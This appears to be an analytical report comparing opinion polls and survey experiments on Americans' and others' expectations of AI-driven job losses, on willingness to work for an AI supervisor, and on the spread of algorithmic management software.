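The two polls differ much more among middle-aged people than among the young, which helps explain Quinnipiac's low figure in 2025. That year, 56% of Quinnipiac's Gen X respondents expected fewer jobs, compared with 75% of Bentley-Gallup's 45-to-59 group, who were almost exactly the same ages. The gap was still 17 points a year later. Perhaps people nearing retirement think about the next few years when they answer Quinnipiac's question, which mentions no date, and think further ahead when Bentley-Gallup asks about the next ten years.

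### Workers' own jobs

Gallup's August 2026 poll is the closest match to Quinnipiac's question about people's own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Gallup's interviewers also used random digit dialing and reached 1,200 adults, 507 of them employed (Gallup, 2026).

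Earlier in the year, Gallup had asked a much larger sample of workers how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their current job within five years. O'Brien and Sanders reported that 18% thought it very or somewhat likely. At the high end, a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 9 June found 53% of adults worried that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

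| Poll | What people answered | Time horizon | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | How concerned they were that AI may make their job obsolete | None | 800 workers | 30% very or somewhat concerned |
| Fox News, March 2026 | How concerned they were that AI could eliminate their current job | None | Employed registered voters | About 70% not very or not at all concerned |
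| Gallup, August 2026 (Saad) | Whether they worried that technology could make their job obsolete | Near future | 507 workers | 27% worried |
| Gallup, February 2026 (O'Brien and Sanders) | How likely it was that technology would eliminate their current job | 5 years | 23,717 workers | 18% very or somewhat likely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 (Europe Sun) | Whether they worried that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job | None | 4,531 adults | 53% worried |

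In polls by Quinnipiac and Fox News, and in Gallup's August poll, around three in ten workers were concerned about their own jobs. The gap between that figure and the much larger share of people who expect national job losses therefore appears in other polls as well as Quinnipiac's.

The 7-point rise in Gallup's figure is less secure than the headline suggests. Gallup gives a margin of error of ±6 points for workers, which implies an effective sample of only about 270. If the 2025 poll was equally precise, the margin on the change is

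1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 270 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 270) = 0.071

or about 7 points, the same size as the rise itself. On its own, this poll would leave real doubt about whether worry had increased at all. But Quinnipiac found a 9-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026, using a separate sample. Averaging the two changes, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rise of about 8 points, with a margin of about ±4. Concern among workers about their own jobs almost certainly did increase.

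Gallup's five-year question has a much smaller margin of error, at ±0.9 points. The share of workers who thought they were likely to lose their job to technology rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026, a small but real increase. That 18% is well below the 27% who worried about obsolescence six months later, but the two figures are compatible because workers can worry about a loss they consider unlikely.

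Gallup's time horizon may also lower its figure. A worker who expects to be replaced in eight years could answer "very concerned" to Quinnipiac and "not likely" to Gallup. Gallup's wording tends to raise the figure, because its list included robots and automation in general. A warehouse worker who fears being replaced by a robotic arm but has never thought about AI would count toward Gallup's 18% but might not count toward Quinnipiac's 30%.

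### "You" and "your household"

The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 53% is so much higher for at least two reasons. First, a household can contain several jobs. If 30% of workers have a job that seems at risk, then in a household with two workers whose risks are unrelated, the chance that at least one job seems at risk is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Many households have only one worker or none, which would lower the overall figure, but the example shows how much it can rise without anyone feeling more worried about their own work. Second, retired parents can answer yes because they are worried about the job of a son or daughter who lives with them.

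Second, the 53% may include people who are only slightly worried. Europe Sun contrasts it with 37% who were "not worried at all", and the remaining 10% were unsure or gave no answer. Adding the 21% of workers who told Quinnipiac they were "not so concerned", rather than "not concerned at all", would raise its figure from 30% to 51%. Either explanation could account for nearly the whole gap, so it's impossible to tell from the two polls how much each contributes.

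Answers to the household question also divided more along party lines than the answers workers gave Quinnipiac about their own jobs, where concern was about the same in both parties. On the household question, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried, a 14-point gap close to the 17-point gap on Quinnipiac's job-opportunities question. People may rely more on their general view of AI when they think about a household member's job, which they know less well than their own.

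### Which workers worry

Gallup's earlier polls show that graduates account for most of the recent increase in worry. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of workers with a college degree who worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among workers without a degree was almost unchanged at 24%. By August 2026, the shares were 29% for graduates and 25% for everyone else, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). That 4-point difference is well within the margin of error for groups this small, and Quinnipiac found no gap. But the 21-point rise among graduates over five years is too large to be chance, and it began around the time software became able to write passable reports and computer code.

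The polls differ on age. In Gallup's poll, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 worried that their jobs would become obsolete, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over. With about 250 workers in each group, a gap of around 14 points would slightly exceed its margin of error of roughly ±10 or 11 points. Quinnipiac found no such pattern, but its age groups were smaller, so Gallup's result deserves somewhat more weight. So younger workers may really be more worried about their own jobs than older ones.

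The polls also differ on whether people who use AI more are more afraid of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, the richest households used AI the most and were the least concerned. Gallup's surveys could compare individual workers. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis examined four rounds of these surveys between 2023 and early 2026 and found that workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Both patterns can hold, because well-paid workers may use AI a lot and feel secure for other reasons, such as savings or seniority, even if heavy users worry more than light users within each pay group.

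Workers whose employers use AI are also somewhat more likely to expect job loss. In the February 2026 survey, 23% of workers at organizations that had adopted AI thought their job was likely to disappear within five years. About four in ten workers worked in such organizations, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 15%. This difference doesn't show that adopting AI causes the fear, because employers probably adopt AI first where it can do more of the work. Makridis also found an exception among workers with well-structured management, for whom using AI did not raise anxiety.

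### Opinion before ChatGPT

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 73% of Americans surveyed by Gallup and Northeastern University already thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Whether pessimism has grown since then depends on which later poll is used. The share was slightly lower in Quinnipiac's survey, at 70%, and modestly higher in Bentley-Gallup's, at 79%. Gallup's three answers in 2017 add up to 100%, with no undecided share, so the fairest comparison is with people who gave a view in 2026. Among them, the share was 74% at Quinnipiac and 83% at Pew, which means anything from almost no change to a 10-point rise. The 2017 survey also defined AI more broadly, as "computers, robots or other technology" able to do human tasks, which may have brought factory robots to mind.

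The answers by type of job support that interpretation. In 2017, 82% of blue-collar workers and 71% of white-collar workers expected a net loss of jobs. Quinnipiac's equivalent figures in 2026 were 73% and 71%.

The share of workers worried about their own jobs has doubled since 2017, while the majority expecting national job losses has grown a little or not at all over roughly the same period. When Gallup first asked workers in 2017 whether they worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, 13% said they did. The figure never exceeded 17% through 2021, but it was 27% in August 2026.

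Americans in 2017 were also optimistic about AI's overall effects. About three-quarters expected it to change life and work fundamentally within a decade, and 77% of those people thought the changes would be mostly or very positive. That is nearly six in ten adults, many of whom must also have expected fewer jobs. Little of that optimism remains. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 9% thought AI did more good than harm, 39% thought it did more harm than good, and 52% saw equal amounts of both.

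*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. On balance, respondents still expected AI to make the economy grow faster, but without adding jobs. A person can therefore expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting a recession.

### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI and jobs than people in most of the other countries surveyed. Pew asked its question about the next 20 years in 37 countries, and Lippert (2026) presented the results in September in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, the third-highest share, behind South Korea and Australia at 76% each. The median across the 37 countries was 46%, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*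 (2026). The American figure appears to be the June result again, so it isn't a second confirmation.

Americans were less likely to be unsure, which explains part of the 25-point gap between the United States and the international median. The median share answering "not sure" was 25%, against 14% of Americans. The other medians were 46% for fewer jobs, 13% for not much difference and 9% for more jobs, so roughly 68% of people with a view expected fewer jobs. The equivalent American figure is 83%, which narrows the gap to 15 points. This suggests that differences in certainty account for around 10 of the 25 points, though the calculation is approximate because each median may come from a different country.

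In nearly every country, few people expect more jobs. Nigeria was the only country where that view was ahead, by 27% to 26%, a lead too small to mean much. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the most common answer. In the other 34 countries, people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more.

People in richer countries were more pessimistic. TechSpot suggests this is because they expect AI to take mostly white-collar jobs, which are more common in rich economies. Another possible reason is familiarity, since people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. The results within middle-income countries slightly favor familiarity. Richer and better-educated people there were more likely to expect fewer jobs, but much of the difference was because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. As people in those countries become more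 familiar with AI, the share expecting fewer jobs could rise even if nobody who already has an opinion changes it.

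## Experiments on beliefs about AI and jobs

Workers who fear losing their job to automation also tend to want more from government. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers and job seekers. Those who saw no chance of losing their job to automation within ten years favored an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain they would favored a rate of one third. Fear may have changed their views on tax, but Golin and Rauh point out that workers who find it hard to adapt might both fear automation more and want a larger welfare state. An ordinary poll can't separate these explanations because it only records which views people hold together.

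A survey experiment can. Researchers randomly give respondents different wording or information, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, adaptability and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from what they read or from chance. In the simplest case,

effect = average answer of people given the information − average answer of people not given it

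Golin and Rauh told randomly chosen workers what chance of losing their jobs people in the same occupation had reported in a 2020 survey. The figure was higher than some workers' own guesses and lower than others'. Workers whose figure was 50 to 100 percentage points above their guess then favored a tax rate 4 points higher. The pattern among uninformed workers would predict a rise of roughly 9 to 18 points if these workers had fully believed the figure. They probably believed it only partly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the link between fear of job loss and support for higher taxes comes from other differences between workers who are afraid and those who aren't.

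Most of these experiments recruit people online, often from panels that pay members to answer surveys. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but panel members may react differently from people who don't join panels. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether information changes people's beliefs than of how many people it would affect across a country.

### What changes people's expectations

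Evidence about past technology can make people less pessimistic about the job market. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. One random group read a text, citing a study of industrial robots in 17 countries, which said that digital technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. Concern about higher unemployment was 0.15 standard deviations lower in this group than among people who read nothing. If worry follows a bell curve, a drop of this size would reduce the share of people above a particular level of worry from 50% to about 44%.

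On the same scale, the rise in Quinnipiac's job-opportunities figure from 56% to 70% is about 0.37 standard deviations. One short text about robots therefore moved opinion about two-fifths as far as it shifted in the eleven months before March 2026, but in the opposite direction. The questions differ, and respondents in 2019 had never seen ChatGPT, but many people don't seem to hold their forecasts very firmly.

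Another group read that robots shift work from less qualified to more qualified workers. This had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally.

Arntz and colleagues also asked a random group about policies and career plans before mentioning automation, and the change in order had no notable effect. This is only partly reassuring about Quinnipiac's question order, because the experiment tested whether thinking about automation affects views on policy. It also did not test the wording of the forecast question. A direct test of that wording would give half of a sample Quinnipiac's three answers and the other half Pew's four, which include "not sure".

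*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), from UC Merced, describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon, who works at the university, and Baobao Zhang. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into a control group and three groups that read forecasts giving 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the date for job losses from "transformative AI". Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. Many respondents presumably did not believe the dates. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. AI has improved so much since then that a similar warning might be more convincing now.

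Workers respond more clearly to information about their own occupation. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) told a random group of employed Germans what share of their occupation's core tasks a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do, according to experts. The survey had 3,012 respondents in total. The information raised workers' concern about their professional future by about 0.10 standard deviations and their expectation of changes at work by about 0.13 standard deviations.

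General information seems to change people's general expectations but not what they expect for themselves. Golin and Rauh describe an experiment by Ladreit (2022) in which information about the whole economy changed people's estimates of the overall risk but not of the risk to their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The pessimistic statement made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when arguing for or against government action, but none of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job within five years.

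This may help explain why far more Americans expect fewer job opportunities than worry about their own jobs. Most news about AI and employment is general, and such news mostly affects what people expect for the country as a whole. The 9-point rise in workers' concern that Quinnipiac found would then need a more personal cause, such as seeing AI do part of one's own work. But a year of headlines influences people much more than a single statement in a survey, so news coverage could still be responsible.

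### Whether people are too optimistic about themselves

The tendency to underestimate one's own risks may be weaker than many psychologists have thought. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that the usual way of measuring this tendency can make people look optimistic even when nobody is biased.

Suppose that 90 workers each have a 2% chance of losing their job and ten have a 52% chance. The average risk is 7%. A researcher asks them to compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3, much lower, to +3, much higher. The 90 workers are 5 points below the average and answer −1. The other ten are 45 points above it but can't go higher than +3. The group's average answer is

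(90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = −0.6

which looks like optimism, although every worker knows their own risk exactly. Harris and colleagues ran five studies designed to avoid such problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. If that also applies to losing a job, workers might overestimate their own risk.

Even researchers who accept that the bias exists find that it depends on the situation. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, who found that people were less optimistic about events they couldn't control and when they compared themselves with someone close to them. Workers have little control over whether their employer adopts AI, which should reduce optimism. But Quinnipiac's questions may lead workers to compare themselves with an entire country,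 which should increase it.

The German workers surveyed by Lergetporer and colleagues underestimated how much of their occupation machines could do, especially in highly automatable occupations. This is the most direct evidence of misplaced confidence, because the researchers could compare workers' beliefs with an expert rating. But people who know little about automation tend to guess somewhere in the middle, so workers in the most automatable occupations would guess too low even if they weren't optimistic about their own jobs. To test for optimism, researchers would also need to ask workers about other people's occupations.

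Workers also don't seem especially confident when asked to estimate their own risk. Golin and Rauh's respondents gave themselves an average 35% chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years, and almost 40% put the chance above 50%. In the survey by Arntz and colleagues, more than a quarter worried about becoming unemployed within five years. Experts at the time estimated that a smaller share was at high risk over one or two decades. People can underestimate what machines can do and still overestimate how soon employers will use them.

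Another explanation for the gap is that people base the two judgments on different things. Arntz and colleagues found only a weak correlation between respondents' worries about the economy and about themselves. Concern about their own unemployment was closely related to their job and employment situation, but concern about total unemployment was not. In the United States, left-wing respondents were 0.2 standard deviations more worried about total unemployment than right-wing ones, even after the researchers adjusted for jobs and backgrounds. Some groups even worry more about themselves. Among the 6,224 respondents in *What is Work For?* (2026), people who valued work mainly for status were highly concerned about AI's threat to their own jobs but less concerned about its effects on society.

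The Phoenix Center, a US think tank, argues that nobody can call the gap a bias yet, because workers' true risk is still unknown. That is right for any individual worker, but a whole sample's answers can still be inconsistent with each other. Battiston and colleagues asked people for numerical estimates of AI's effect on the number of jobs and of their own chance of losing a job, both over five years. Their data could support a fairly close comparison, although a net change in jobs is not the same as the share of workers who lose one.

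### Support for regulation, retraining and redistribution

Zhang's earlier research suggested that fear of automation has little effect on politics. In three experiments in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), raising awareness of workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce opposition to globalization. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the larger threat to jobs. Golin and Rauh note that the information did change what workers believed about automation, so disbelief doesn't explain this result.

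Later experiments had more varied results:

| Study | What respondents read or saw | Effect on policy views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golin and Rauh | Risk of job loss in their own occupation | Higher preferred taxes and basic income if the risk was worse than they thought |
| Anelli and colleagues, in Battiston and colleagues | Videos of a language model doing their most frequent core task | Changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution |
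| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic political statement | Demand for government intervention up 6.7 points |
| Arntz and colleagues | Evidence that technology need not reduce employment | Less support for intervention among technological optimists, none among pessimists |
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | Early or late dates for job losses | No meaningful change in support for measures such as retraining |

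The results differ partly because some information was about people's own jobs and some was about jobs in general. Golin and Rauh told workers the risk to their own occupation, and the effects were large when it came as a shock. Workers who saw a risk at least 50 points above their own guess wanted a basic income more than twice as high. Menon and Zhang gave everyone a date for job losses in general, and respondents could easily assume those losses would fall on other people. However, information about people's own type of work doesn't always have a large effect. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with news about technology's impact on either routine or white-collar work, and average responses were modest.

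The studies also measured different policies. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between policies that compensate workers and policies that protect them by preventing technological change. It found that people concerned about technology were more likely to want to slow it down, but little evidence that they wanted more compensation. Anelli and colleagues' results fit that pattern, but Golin and Rauh's don't. The results may differ because a high probability of losing a job makes people think about how they would live without a wage, while a video of AI doing their work makes them think about the AI.

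Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents saw AI mainly as a substitute for workers and 33.5% saw it as complementing their skills. The first group preferred to tax and regulate AI, while the second preferred to help workers adapt. If the same news pushes the two groups toward different policies, average support for each policy may hardly change.

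In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 64% of people who read no statement wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The balanced statement raised this share by 4.0 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But support for redistribution rose by a similar small amount whichever statement people read, so pessimism can't explain that increase. Reading about the subject at all may have caused it.

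About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people and no longer found any difference in demand for intervention between those who had read different statements. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on each difference was around ±5 points, so the follow-up could have missed the smaller effects but would probably have detected the 6.7-point one if it had survived in full. Arntz and colleagues, by contrast, found in their follow-up that beliefs hadn't returned to their earlier level. Factual evidence may influence people for longer than a politician's argument does.

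People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition about AI on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample did. The survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, which probably discouraged some people from signing.

### Trust in democracy

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, tested whether expecting job losses affects people's view of democracy. They first analyzed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who saw AI as replacing work were less satisfied with democracy than those who saw it as creating work, even after the researchers accounted for political views, attitudes to technology and personal background. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could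 Destroy Democracy* dates the answers to 2021 and gives their average as 3.16 on a five-point scale. That is only slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3, so Europeans were close to evenly balanced on the question, although the article describes the average as well above the midpoint.

The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others read about the reverse. In both countries, people who read about job losses reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future. ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no figure.

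The experiments show that the two descriptions had different effects, but not whether the pessimistic one reduced trust or the optimistic one increased it. A group that read neither would have helped to show which. Participants may also have been describing how they would feel in the imagined future, rather than how they felt about democracy that day. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* acknowledges that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism.

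Other experiments give only partial support. Golin and Rauh found that workers who received bad news about their occupation were less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election, and those who received good news were more likely to. But Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while their optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement came with a politician's promise to protect workers, which may have made political action seem more worthwhile than a bare prediction of job losses would.

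### Training and careers

Lergetporer and colleagues found that information about automation made some workers more willing to train. In highly automatable occupations, people who received no information gave themselves a 37.6% chance of taking further training. The information raised this estimate by 4.6 percentage points and the estimated chance of retraining for a different career by 5.2 points. It had almost no effect on the estimate for further training in occupations that were hard to automate.

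Golin and Rauh found no effect on plans to retrain or change occupation, although workers who received bad news became more likely to say they would join a union. The kind of information may matter here too. The German workers learned how many of their tasks a machine could do, which suggests that new skills would help, while the Americans learned only how likely they were to lose their jobs. Germany also subsidizes some longer training courses, so retraining may have seemed more affordable there.

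Even in Germany, the information did not make workers more likely to request details of training programs or ways to pay for them. Requesting details takes less effort than enrolling in a course, so actual training probably rose less than the stated increase, if it rose at all. Respondents' most common reasons for not training were money and lack of support from their employer, and the information changed neither.

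Students' choices are another check on stated intentions. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that students were avoiding degrees with high AI exposure, which lead to work AI could do or assist with. Students may doubt the predictions, expect courses and jobs to adapt, or be unsure which degree would be safer.

Two experiments registered for 2026 should provide better evidence. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* tests whether information about AI changes people's preferences among educational and vocational fields. In *Adapting to AI*, researchers plan to tell a random group of undergraduates at a large US state university how generative AI has changed various occupations, and to give the others unrelated information. They will then link the students' answers to university records to see whether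 those who say they will change their major actually do.

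## Working for an AI supervisor

In March 2026, interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults whether they would be willing to work with an AI program as their direct supervisor, which would give them tasks and decide their hours. Fifteen percent were willing, 80% were unwilling and 5% gave no answer.

| Group | Willing | Unwilling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 15% | 80% |
| Gen Z | 18% | 82% |
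| Millennials | 19% | 76% |
| Gen X | 12% | 83% |
| Baby boomers | 13% | 80% |
| Silent Generation | 7% | 78% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 20% | 75% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 11% | 84% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 12% | 85% |
| Over $200,000 | 13% | 85% |
| White-collar workers | 11% | 88% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% | 81% |

At least three-quarters of every group were unwilling to work for an AI supervisor. Men and women were about equally willing (15% and 14%), although women were much more concerned about losing their own jobs. Republicans were slightly more willing than Democrats (16% and 12%).

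Age made less difference than the share willing to work for an AI supervisor suggests. Only 7% of the Silent Generation were willing, but 15% gave no answer, perhaps because few people over 80 are considering another job. The share who were unwilling was about the same as in other generations. Almost everyone in Gen Z answered, so Gen Z was above average in both willingness and unwillingness.

Willingness differed most clearly by income, with 20% of people in households earning under $50,000 a year willing, compared with about 12% of everyone else. If the lowest income group had 350 respondents and the other groups had 850 in total, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±6 points, so the difference is probably real. People on low incomes may feel less able to turn down a job, or may have had worse human managers. The gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers was 5 points,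 which is within its margin of error of about ±7.

### What "willing" leaves open

Quinnipiac didn't mention pay, whether a worker could appeal to a human, or what other jobs were available, any of which could change a person's answer. Someone who refuses an AI supervisor at the same wage might accept one for $3 more an hour, and someone with no other offer might accept one for lower pay.

Quinnipiac found that most people dislike the idea of working for an AI supervisor, but didn't measure how strongly. A survey experiment could do this by offering people a choice between a job with a human supervisor at $25 an hour and an otherwise identical job with an AI supervisor at a randomly varied wage. If half of people chose the AI supervisor at $27, the typical person would want about 8% more pay to work for one.

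The question also didn't offer the option of being supervised by both a human and an AI. A question about medical scans in the same poll did include a combined option. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading scans, 81% would want to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Some of the 80% who rejected an AI supervisor would probably accept software that planned their week if a human manager could overrule it.

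In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 30% of adults were comfortable with companies using AI to screen job applications, while 64% were not. The 30% is twice the share who would work for an AI supervisor, though the questions are too different for an exact comparison. An applicant is screened once, and a person may still choose among the finalists, whereas a supervisor affects an employee every working day. Comfort was slightly lower for AI that screened bank loans (27%) or health insurance claims (23%), and much higher for AI that helped police identify suspects (53%). Triantoro, the Quinnipiac business professor, suggested that people object most when AI influences personal outcomes, and supervisors influence many of those outcomes.

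Fortune reported on a survey of 2,000 young Americans in which one in ten wanted AI to replace their boss. That is fewer than the 18% of Gen Z who told Quinnipiac they were willing to have an AI supervisor, as one would expect, since people can be willing to have one without preferring it. Most of the Gen Z respondents in the survey Fortune reported thought an AI boss would be nicer, fairer and more neutral. Some gave the reason that it "won't hit on me", and some predicted that they could easily manipulate it.

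A survey by Resume Now, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found much more enthusiasm for AI managers than Quinnipiac did. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, 34% of workers would prefer to report to an AI manager and 62% to a human. Two-thirds thought AI-led management would make the workplace fairer and more efficient, and 73% supported using AI in decisions about hiring, firing and budgets. The 34% figure is more than double the 15% in Quinnipiac's survey who were willing to have an AI manager, even though anyone who prefers one should also be willing to have one. Differences in the samples and wording must account for the gap. Quinnipiac used a probability sample and has no career product to sell, so its figure is the safer estimate for the whole population.

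The 15% is a single reading, so it can't show whether acceptance is growing. The trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) list the questions asked in earlier polls, and the AI-supervisor question isn't among them. Some news reports still presented the result as a sign of growing acceptance. TechRadar's headline was *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss*, and ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026) reported that Americans were "increasingly" saying yes. TechRadar also described the 15% as a share of workers, but it is a share of all adults. The Decoder accurately reported from the same result that four out of five people reject an AI boss.

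Even so, the 15% of American adults who would work for an AI supervisor amount to about 40 million people. Many of them are retired or happy in their current jobs, but an employer could still fill many AI-supervised jobs without persuading anyone else.

### How much management software already does

The hypothetical AI program in Quinnipiac's survey only assigned tasks and set schedules. A supervisor's job also includes monitoring and evaluating work, and hiring or firing people. Many employers already use software to assign tasks, set schedules, and perform other supervisory duties, a practice known as algorithmic management.

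The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of algorithmic tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The survey did not cover hiring or firing. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents the results.

| Type of tool | Examples | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
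| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Allocating schedules, tasks or clients | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | Tracking hours, speed, location or the tone of calls | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Setting targets, rewarding or sanctioning performance | About 90% | 35% | 11% |
| At least one tool | Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it has even one tool, which could be a program that records working hours. The tool need not use AI, and it may only collect data for a human manager to read. These figures therefore don't mean that nine in ten Americans have an AI supervisor. The OECD survey also leaves out firms too small to have mid-level managers, which probably use less of this software.

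The American results are unusually uniform. More than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, and very few said fewer than eight. American firms may buy large software packages that include most of these functions. Some managers may also have answered yes to every item without checking. The differences among the tools in Europe and Japan look more informative. Firms there use evaluation tools much less than instruction and monitoring tools. In every country surveyed, firms were also less likely to use software to penalize poor work (14% overall) than to reward good work (23%).

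Estimates of the adoption of algorithmic management depend heavily on whom researchers ask. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, compares several EU surveys. In a 2024 survey of working conditions, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. A Eurobarometer poll put the share at 51.3%. But in a 2024 survey of employers, only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management.

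Differences in firm size can explain much of that gap. Suppose a country has 100 firms. Fifteen have 60 workers each and use algorithmic management software, while the other 85 have 15 workers each and do not. Only 15% of firms use the software, but they employ 900 of the 2,175 workers, or 41%. The surveys also used different wording, so firm size probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

According to EPRS, most of this software helps human managers rather than replacing them, but it often makes work more intense even when a human oversees it. Ordinary office tools can have a similar effect, even if nobody bought them for that purpose. For example, a program for handling customer requests also records how quickly each employee answers.

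Managers who use algorithmic management have mixed views of it. In the OECD survey, 60% said it improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. But nearly two-thirds had noticed at least one problem:

- 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.
- 27% could not follow the software's logic.
- 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' health.

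The workers under these managers might give a less favorable account, since a tool can increase a manager's autonomy while reducing everyone else's. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, called the adoption rates "alarming" in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, but the survey can't show how well these safeguards work.

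### Platforms, Amazon and Uber

The software behind delivery and ride-hailing apps is the nearest thing to a complete AI supervisor. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and the approach has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. App workers can earn less than the minimum wage, and can lose their income overnight if the company switches off their account.

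Even these apps differ from the program Quinnipiac described, because they assign tasks but don't fully control schedules. Drivers and couriers can usually choose when to log in. Many people value that freedom and may accept an algorithm's orders to get it, so the number of people who work through apps is weak evidence that they would accept an AI supervisor in a job with fixed hours.

Other examples in coverage of the poll fit less well. ARY News reported that Amazon had laid off thousands of managers because it had introduced AI to take over some of its middle managers' duties. Amazon did cut many management jobs, but its own statements don't support the claim that AI took over the work. In an October 2025 memo, Amazon announced a cut of about 14,000 corporate roles to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers of management. The company called AI a transformative technology and said it needed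 to be leaner to move quickly, but it didn't claim that AI was already doing the managers' work.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*). He attributed them to culture, saying that fast growth had left the company with too many layers. In January 2026, Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts, again citing bureaucracy but this time not mentioning AI (Amazon, 2026). Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest of several companies to target managers.

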